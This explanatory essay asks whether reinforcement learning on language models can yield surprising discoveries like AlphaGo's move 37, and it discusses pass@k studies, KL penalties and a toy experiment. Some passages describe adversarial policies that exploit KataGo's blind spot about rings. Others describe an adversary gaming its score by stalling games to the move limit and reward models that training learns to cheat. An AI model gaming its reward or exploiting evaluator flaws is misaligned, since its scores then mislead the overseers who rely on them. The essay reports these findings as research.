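Suppose that rings appear in one position in 10,000, and that the network always estimates +1 in these positions but the player goes on to lose. The squared error in each is (−1 − 1)² = 4, so together they add only 0.0004 to the average training error, and correcting them would barely reduce it. By comparison, an evenly balanced position has a squared error of 1 even if the network gives it the ideal estimate of 0, because someone always wins.

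Self-play may even reinforce the mistake. If both players are copies of the same network, both evaluate the endangered ring as safe, so the attacker often won't attack it. The ring then survives, and the recorded result agrees with the network's estimate. A value network learns to predict who wins when a program like itself plays both sides, so its predictions can be poor against an opponent that plays differently.

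A program can also become more vulnerable as it improves. Tseng and colleagues tested the transformer and a convolutional program at several stages of training, and both lost more often to the original adversary as they became stronger. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern with an early version of the attack. A very weak KataGo network often escaped because, like human beginners, it made unnecessary defensive moves when far ahead, and some of these happened to save the threatened group. A stronger network plays elsewhere for more points, which is correct as long as it has evaluated the group accurately.

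The adversary's training score was also an imperfect proxy for winning. While preparing the gift attack, Tseng and colleagues found that the adversary was prolonging games to the 900-move limit with long fights over repeated captures. The program then scored the unfinished position, which could favour the adversary even if it would have lost by playing on. At one point, this happened in 59% of games. Counting such games as losses reduced the share to 22%, and imposing a penalty larger than any normal loss eliminated them.

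A high estimate from AlphaGo's own value network was therefore weak evidence that move 37 was good. KataGo's later favorable evaluation adds some evidence, because KataGo is far stronger and was trained separately. But the ring worked against every major self-play program that people tried it on, so these programs share at least some errors, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent evaluators. The move is also supported by the fact that people have since understood the shoulder hit and adopted it in their own play, while nobody has adopted the adversary's openings.

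### Was KataGo treated fairly?

KataGo's defenders can point out that no human champion has to face an opponent who has played a million practice games against a frozen copy of them. A person who lost to a ring once would ask what had happened and avoid the next one. If researchers could practice against a frozen copy of a professional, they might well find a sequence that beats it every time.

This explains how the adversary found the weakness, but not why such a crude one was there. Pelrine exploited it without access to the KGS bot's network and without needing a million games. To allow for an attacker's advantage in choosing where to look, Tseng and colleagues propose calling a program "human-robust" if its games contain no points where a person of ordinary skill could take over a few decisions and reliably do much better. KataGo fails this test because even an amateur who took over would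 capture the stones inside the ring almost every time. A sequence that beat a professional who could not learn between games would more likely exploit something that is hard for everyone.

Freezing matters more for how dangerous the attacks are in practice. Each time KataGo's developers added positions from a known attack, that attack soon stopped working. A program that kept learning from its losses might stay ahead of an attacker who needed hundreds of GPU-days for each new version of the attack. Tseng and colleagues mention this kind of defence but didn't test it.

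Others have questioned whether KataGo was superhuman to begin with. *Go has been un-solved* belongs to a dispute over that word, which people had used for Go programs without much thought for the worst case. Average strength is a program's expected result against the opponents it normally meets. Worst-case strength is its result against whichever opponent does best against it:

average = Σ q(o) W(o), worst case = min W(o),

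where W(o) is the program's win rate against opponent o and q(o) is how often it meets that opponent. If one opponent in 1,000 uses a ring and wins every time, the average falls by at most 0.1 percentage points, while the worst case falls to zero. KataGo is superhuman by the first measure and was not by the second, at least until its developers responded.

Strong average play in Go did not guarantee strong worst-case play, even though the game seemed a favourable case. Its rules are exact, an opponent can only place a stone or pass, and self-play already trains a program against an opponent playing to win. In theory, ideal self-play converges on a strategy that nobody can exploit, but the ring attack shows how far KataGo's actual training was from that ideal.

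### No human prior at the start

The adversary began with random weights and never imitated human games, so its strange play is only indirect evidence of how optimisation changes a program that starts near human behaviour. It does show that rewarding a program purely for results can lead it to moves unlike those of people or of the strong program it plays against, and that these moves can win without reflecting any general skill.

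The experiments suggest that the starting point affects which strategies a program finds. Wang and colleagues started their adversary from random weights partly so that it would explore the victim's weaknesses and not simply become a better Go player. When Tseng and colleagues later started an adversary from the victim's own network, its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which time other adversaries had made clear progress. It might have improved eventually, but a policy that already plays good Go gives very little probability to the bad-looking moves that build a ring, and it has to lose many games before those moves start to win. A human-trained prior might keep a program from finding such strategies for the same reason, at least for a while. No one has yet tested this with an adversary that started from human games.

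## Does the evidence carry over to language models trained by reinforcement learning?

A language model is a policy in the same sense as AlphaGo's policy network. Its moves are tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Companies first train it to predict human text, which produces the base model, and then use reinforcement learning to make its answers score better. AlphaGo also started from human data, so people often cite move 37 as a preview of what this later training will do. The argument has four premises:

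1. A model of human behaviour gave move 37 a negligible probability.
2. AlphaGo played the move because of optimisation for winning, not by chance.
3. The move served that objective.
4. Other systems that start from human data and then go through reinforcement learning will also come to produce useful outputs that a model of human behaviour would almost never produce.

### What the games support

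DeepMind's figure of one in ten thousand supports the claim that a human player would have had a negligible chance of choosing move 37, at least for strong amateurs before 2016. The earlier doubts about calibration and hindsight still apply. Google also gave the same figure for Lee Sedol's move 78, so people play such unlikely moves too. AlphaZero's chess plans and the ring attack on KataGo have no comparable published figure.

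Move 37 is unlikely to have been chance, because AlphaGo played the move its search had visited most and KataGo later chose the same shoulder hit independently. But optimisation doesn't fully explain why AlphaGo preferred it to other moves of about the same value. Four runs of AlphaZero split evenly between two replies to the Ruy Lopez only because their random starting weights differed.

Move 37 was sound, but AlphaGo could probably have won without it. The shortened 3-3 invasion is a better example of a departure from human play that served the training objective, since professionals adopted it. The ring attack also served the objective of the program that used it, but a novice could beat that program, so success at the training objective doesn't imply general skill.

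AlphaGo is also an imperfect precedent for language models. Reinforcement learning shaped its value network but not the prior that rated move 37 so low, and AlphaGo chose the move through tree search. Reinforcement learning on a language model changes the policy, and the model then usually answers without tree search. AlphaZero and KataGo are no closer, because their reinforcement learning started from random weights. The closest matches are AlphaGo Master, AlphaStar and the Diplomacy program Diplodocus, which all began with human games and then changed their policies by reinforcement learning.

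Diplodocus did surprise experts. Markus Zijlstra, a strong Diplomacy player who worked on a related program, told Dharna and colleagues that Diplodocus played Germany, traditionally an army power, mostly with fleets. This left Germany's western border weak, but most players of France saw no threat in a German navy, so they didn't attack. In one game as England, Diplodocus abandoned its entire homeland, recaptured it later and finished in a strong position. Zijlstra thinks experienced players would score better on average if they copied some of these strategies, but he finds them uncomfortably risky. These cases fit the fourth premise better than move 37 does, although Zijlstra chose them from memory and there is no reported probability for them from the human-trained policy.

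### What would count as an unlikely text

Comparing the probability of a language model's whole answer with that of move 37 would be misleading, because every long text is improbable. If a model writes 1,000 tokens and gives each one a probability of two thirds, the whole text has a probability of about 1 in 10^176, so even an ordinary answer of that length is far less likely than move 37.

Negligible probability is meaningful only for a type of answer, such as all correct solutions to a problem or all solutions that use a certain method. The probability of a type is the sum of the probabilities of every text in it. A single rare token isn't a good equivalent of a rare move, because the model can often express the same idea in other words.

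The fourth premise then becomes a claim about methods and solutions. The question is whether reinforcement learning can make a successful method common if the base model would use it only once in 10,000 attempts.

### Why training can miss an unlikely solution

Much recent training uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on code. A common algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each problem. It compares each answer's reward with the group's average, then makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If all the answers fail, their rewards all equal the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

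In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 2,000 training problems and sampled 8 answers to each of 128 problems per step. Over 450 steps, that comes to about 230 answers per problem. If a type of solution had a fixed probability of 1 in 10,000 per answer, it would have a 2.3% chance of appearing at all in those 230 answers. AlphaGo's search could reach a move with the same prior probability within seconds.

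A language model lists every possible next token, just as a Go program lists every legal move. Having 100,000 options instead of 361 makes search harder but would not in itself rule it out. The greater difficulty is that after an odd token the model still has to write hundreds of suitable ones before the checker can judge the result, whereas a Go program can use its value network to evaluate the position immediately after an odd move. If a solution needs three unusual decisions, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, random sampling will produce all three about once in a trillion attempts.

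Yue and colleagues similarly argue that the base model's prior makes reinforcement learning on text practical, because random tokens would almost never earn a reward. But they also argue that most answers far from the prior are nonsense, and that training makes these answers even less likely.

Self-play also gives a Go program a steady supply of successes, because one side wins every game, however weak the program is. A language model working on a fixed problem can fail every time. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) compared four training methods on a path-finding task that the base model never solved. Two of the methods estimate the value of intermediate steps, and the researchers trained the model with those for about five times as long. The model never earned a reward with any of the four. When the base model started with a success rate of about 20%, it learned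 to solve the task with all four methods.

Tree search has the further advantage of giving the network a better target for every move, as Dwarkesh Patel points out in *Eric Jang*, an episode of his podcast in which the robotics researcher Eric Jang explains how to rebuild AlphaGo. Simple reinforcement learning on a language model gives one reward at the end, and the algorithm has to work out which of perhaps 100,000 tokens led to it. If the model samples a brilliant step but the rest of the answer fails, training will discourage that step.

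These differences all make it harder for a language model to learn something its base model almost never does. They come from training on sampled answers with a single reward at the end, so they would shrink if developers added a reliable search over partial answers.

### Rewards and penalties

The rules of Go determine exactly who has won. A mathematics checker is nearly as strict about the final answer, but it does not check the reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to 25 school-level problems that it rarely solved and found valid reasoning for 24 of them. For the trained model, the figure was 23 of 25. Lucky guesses were therefore uncommon on these problems, although both models did somewhat worse on hard contest problems.

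No such checker exists for much of what people ask of a language model, so developers often train a second network to predict which answers people prefer, and use its score as the reward. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, imagined training AlphaGo this way. According to the news site The Decoder, people would compare perhaps 100,000 pairs of Go positions, and a network would learn their "vibe check". AlphaGo would then learn to produce positions that look good to people.

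Such a reward might well have discouraged move 37, since the professional commenting on the game took it for a transmission error. It could also produce strange outputs of a worse kind, because a reward network makes mistakes, as KataGo's value network did about rings, and optimisation tends to find them. A learned reward therefore makes unusual outputs less likely to be good, without necessarily making them rarer. Dharna and colleagues, who are optimistic about machine creativity, stress that the same training process can produce both discoveries and ways of cheating the reward.

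A KL penalty towards the base model seems to be a more direct obstacle. Suppose correct answers get a reward of 1 and all others 0, and the base model answers correctly once in 10,000 times. The best policy multiplies the base model's odds of a correct answer by exp(1/λ), by the formula given earlier for a policy anchored to human play. The model would then answer correctly only 1.5% of the time with λ = 0.2, but 69% of the time with λ = 0.1.

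In practice the penalty is often far weaker or absent. Yue and colleagues left it out when they compared six algorithms, and when they did try it, they set λ to 0.001, which by this formula imposes practically no limit. The formula also describes the end point of ideal training, which a model can't reach if it never samples a correct answer. So in these experiments, the lack of correct answers limited the models much more than the penalty did.

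### How small shifts add up

A trained model can end up far from its base model through many small changes in probability, without a single very unlikely step. Suppose an answer involves 250 choices, and training makes the preferred option at each one 10% more likely than before. The combination of all 250 preferred options becomes about 22 billion times as likely. Training could do this without sampling the full combination, because it can reinforce the choices separately, in different answers and on different problems.

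In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how many token choices account for the improvement from training. They trained a base model with 4 billion weights by GRPO and tested it on 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. Training raised the share of correct answers from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This replaced about 4% of tokens and raised the base model's score to 18.4%, achieving 90.5% of the improvement from training.

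Part of the effect came from the first word, since forcing the base model to open with "Alright", as the trained model almost always did, raised its score to 13.2%. The later replacements had a larger effect. They also changed what the base model wrote around them, since the average answer grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217.

Four per cent of 6,217 tokens is about 250 choices per answer. If the base model had given the trained model's token a probability of 30% each time (an invented figure), it would have matched all 250 choices about once in 10^131 attempts. Yet no single choice would be at all like move 37. The base model also solved some of the problems without help, so other combinations of choices led to correct answers too.

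The experiment shows that a few ordinary-looking decisions can produce most of the gain from reinforcement learning. It doesn't show how unlikely those decisions were under the base model, because the trained model's first choice might have been the base model's close second. The gain also need not come from new ideas, since writing for longer and checking the work would improve the score even with familiar methods.

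### Tests of whether training goes beyond the base model

Yue and colleagues carried out the best-known direct test. They gave base models and versions of them trained by reinforcement learning many attempts at each problem, then measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. When k is in the hundreds, pass@k indicates how many problems a model can solve within a realistic number of attempts.

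Researchers compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using models with 7 to 32 billion weights and problems in mathematics, programming and image reasoning. When the models had only a few attempts at each problem, the trained versions did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models generally caught up and overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

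The next table tracks one 7-billion-weight model during training. The 821 test problems were similar to the training problems but not among them.

| Training steps | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps produced most of the improvement in accuracy and barely reduced coverage. By the end, the model failed on about 43 problems that the base model would have solved within 256 attempts. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 and a trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model did not.

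The pattern doesn't hold on every benchmark in this study. On an easier set of 500 problems, the models trained with the six algorithms all did slightly better than the base model at 256 attempts, solving 96.4% to 97.4% of the problems compared with 96.2%. But the base model could already solve nearly every problem in the set, so it is a poor test of whether training adds new abilities.

Yue and colleagues also measured how well the base model predicted the trained model's answers to two AIME problems. They used perplexity, which depends on the average probability per token, and found that the answers looked like ones the base model would probably write. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because an answer could contain a decisive step that the base model was very unlikely to write and still have low perplexity. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, replacing one token of probability 1 with one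 of probability 1 in 10,000 raises the perplexity by less than 1%.

Training on answers written by a stronger model raised coverage clearly above the base model's. The smaller network could evidently represent solutions that its own reinforcement learning hadn't found, so the limit came at least partly from which solutions it encountered in training.

Several studies from 2026 support the conclusion that standard methods mostly make a model more reliable at producing solutions it could already find. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training language models, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19. The trained model solved none of the ten that the base model had missed, so the team cancelled a longer training run. A difference of one problem means little, though, and 64 attempts would more often than not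 miss a solution that has a 1 in 100 chance of appearing on each attempt.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss of coverage to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. Training narrows the model to one way of answering, and if that way fails on such a problem, the model stops producing the rare answers that worked. A model can lose a good but unlikely approach for the same reason that AlphaGo's improved copy made a worse guide for search than the imitation network did. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues' combined system solved 67.5% of the AIME problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone, although it had to run both models at every step.

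By contrast, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that their method, ProRL, solved problems that the base model failed to solve at any number of attempts they tried. *What Broke & Why* did not test ProRL, but says it differs from ordinary training mainly in its greater number of steps, wide variety of tasks and periodic resets of the reference policy. The resets matter because the penalty then holds the model near a recent version of itself, so small permitted changes can add up, as in the earlier five-round example.

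*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can take a model beyond the base model's abilities, but that standard methods can't do this well because the problems that most need new reasoning give no reward. A curriculum is meant to solve this by first training the model on problems where it sometimes succeeds. Self-play in Go does something similar automatically, since the opponent improves along with the program.

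The two sides therefore disagree less about the mechanism than about how far better training can overcome it. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest better exploration and longer interaction with an environment. Their models were also small by 2026 standards, so their results are weak evidence about training at the largest companies.

### What counting successes can and can't show

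A solution with a 1 in 10,000 chance per attempt has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,024 independent attempts. Yue and colleagues plotted results for at most 1,024 attempts, so they would usually miss a solution as unlikely as move 37.

A base model that fails 1,024 times could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%, at a 95% confidence level. No such test can show that the base model has zero chance of solving a problem, so ProRL's results don't show this either, but they can show a large change. If a trained model succeeds in half its attempts at a problem the base model failed 1,024 times, training has probably made success at least 170 times as likely.

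The trained model may have learned something new even if the base model leads at large k. For example, training could teach a model to solve one hard problem but make it lose a rare solution to another, leaving the total unchanged. To detect this, researchers have to compare which problems each model solved, as Yue and colleagues did for some benchmarks. Even that comparison doesn't show how the model solved each problem.

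That omission matters most for the comparison with Go. A player who never considered move 37 could still have won from the same position. Similarly, a trained model might solve a problem by a method its base model would almost never use, while the base model solves it in the ordinary way. Pass@k would count both as successes. It measures whether training extends the range of problems a model can solve, not whether training produces methods that people would not think of.

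### An experiment with known probabilities

The ideal test would start with an action whose probability under the base model is known exactly. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) built such a test in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, using small language models and a text game. The player has to get past an obstacle, such as a locked chest, using a key or a hammer. The key normally works 80% of the time, but in some games the lock has changed and only the hammer works. A failed key looks the same in both cases. After two or three failures, switching to the hammer is usually the better choice.

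The researchers generated the 9 million games used to train the models, so they could control how often the switch appeared. When it appeared fairly often, reinforcement learning made the models more decisive in both directions, rather than simply favouring the familiar action or the unusual one. For a lock that changes 5% of the time, it lowered the probability of choosing the hammer after one failure from 22% to 10%, and raised it after two failures from 56% to 77%.

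The results were different when the switch was rare. In the least rare of these settings, it appeared in 1 of every 23 decisions made after two failures, and the model learned it in 9 of 10 training runs with small groups. When it appeared in at most 1 of every 232 decisions, the model learned it in none of 90 runs. Training even reduced the base model's small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half, because using the key kept earning rewards.

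With four to eight times as many attempts, however, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch at the 1 in 232 level. Success depended on the number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. Half of the runs succeeded when the expected number of such groups over the whole run was about 35. For the same number of attempts, larger groups were less effective because a second winning switch in a group adds little. With groups of 4, 9 of 10 runs learned the switch, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256.

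By this count, a switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the original 102,400 attempts for an even chance. If the relationship continued in proportion, a switch at 1 in 10,000 would need about 170 times as many, or some 18 million attempts. This is a rough extrapolation from a toy game, but it suggests that a model could learn an action as unlikely as move 37 by sampling, though it would need a very large number of attempts.

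The experiment also showed that a model need not sample each rare action to learn it. In most runs, the model learned to switch to the alternative tool for all nine tested types of obstacle or for none. In one run, the model never tried that tool on a particular obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned a general rule from successes on other obstacles. A large language model trained on many kinds of problems might likewise combine skills into a solution that it had never sampled.

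This is probably the strongest reason to expect something like move 37 from language models. It also explains why tests on a fixed list of hard problems could give mixed results. A model may learn nothing directly from a problem it always fails, but still solve it later because it trained on easier ones. But the models in this experiment had at most 85 million weights and wrote in a tiny artificial language, and the general rule was simple.

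### Move 37 in arguments about AI

In early 2025, Karpathy used "move 37" to name the moment when reinforcement learning finds an action that is new, surprising and secretly brilliant even to experts. He wrote that "you can't get there by expert imitation". This claim fits the behavior of AlphaGo's imitation network almost exactly for the original move 37, the fifth-line shoulder hit in 2016. It is too strong as a general rule, because Lee Sedol found move 78 without help from a reinforcement learning program.

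Karpathy's other remarks are more cautious. The Decoder reports in *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning* that he expects the use of reinforcement learning in language models to keep growing but thinks real breakthroughs will need different ways of learning. One of his reasons is that rewards for intellectual tasks are unreliable and easy to game. In December 2025, Karpathy said that training with verifiable rewards had led models to develop "strategies that look like 'reasoning' to humans" (quoted in Willison, 2025). These positions are compatible because a model can learn to break problems into steps and try again when stuck without finding anything that would surprise an expert.

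Dharna and colleagues make the most direct case for new knowledge. They describe a debate over whether trained models can only fill gaps between their training examples, and conclude from move 37 and other cases that systems trained on rewards can go further. They also cite the poker program Libratus, which beat top professionals in 2017. It sometimes bet many times the amount already in the pot. Experts associated such bets with bad players, but professionals have since adopted them. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver's explanation that self-play accumulates millions of "micro discoveries".

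The cases show that a trained program can go beyond human knowledge. They don't show how often language models will do so, because most of the programs had a precise score and could play an enormous number of games. Silver's micro discoveries are more relevant, since small gains can also accumulate in a language model, but each discovery has to be rewarded before training can build on it.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect the next generation of AI agents to gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience, after a period in which AI learned mainly from human data. In a talk covered by Physics World, Silver said that the deepest question is how a system can learn to solve problems for itself, and that giving it existing human knowledge doesn't answer that question.

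Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has taken this idea further. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by its investor Sequoia Capital, says the company uses reinforcement learning with no pre-training and no human data. That is closer to AlphaGo Zero than to the AlphaGo that played move 37. If the company succeeds, it will show what a system can learn from experience alone, but not that a language model can depart from what it learned from human data. The company's decision to avoid human data even suggests some doubt that a language model can.

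Yue and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the same programs. They argue that AlphaGo Zero could keep improving because it started without a prior and had a much smaller set of actions to explore than a language model does. The contrast is useful but too sharp, because AlphaGo Master started from human games and still became far stronger than any human player. A human prior need not limit how strong a policy becomes if search can reliably find better moves and training can teach them to the policy.

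Mathematics is now the most obvious place to look for an equivalent of move 37 in language models. An amateur named Price used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The mathematician Terence Tao told Scientific American (*An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*) that the people who had worked on it "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". His remark fits the idea that human convention can hide a good option, though he wasn't talking about AlphaGo. The solution is a real discovery, but nobody seems to have published how likely the base model was to take the same first step. Without that, we can't tell whether reinforcement learning made an unlikely idea common or the base model would already have suggested it readily.

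Someone with access to both models could estimate the missing probability. They could divide the solution into steps, sample many continuations from the base model at the start of each step, and count how many take that step, however they word it. If the base model took each of four steps 10% of the time, the whole route would have a probability of 1 in 10,000, and a few hundred samples per step would be enough to estimate it. Repeating the procedure with the trained model would show which steps reinforcement learning had made more likely.
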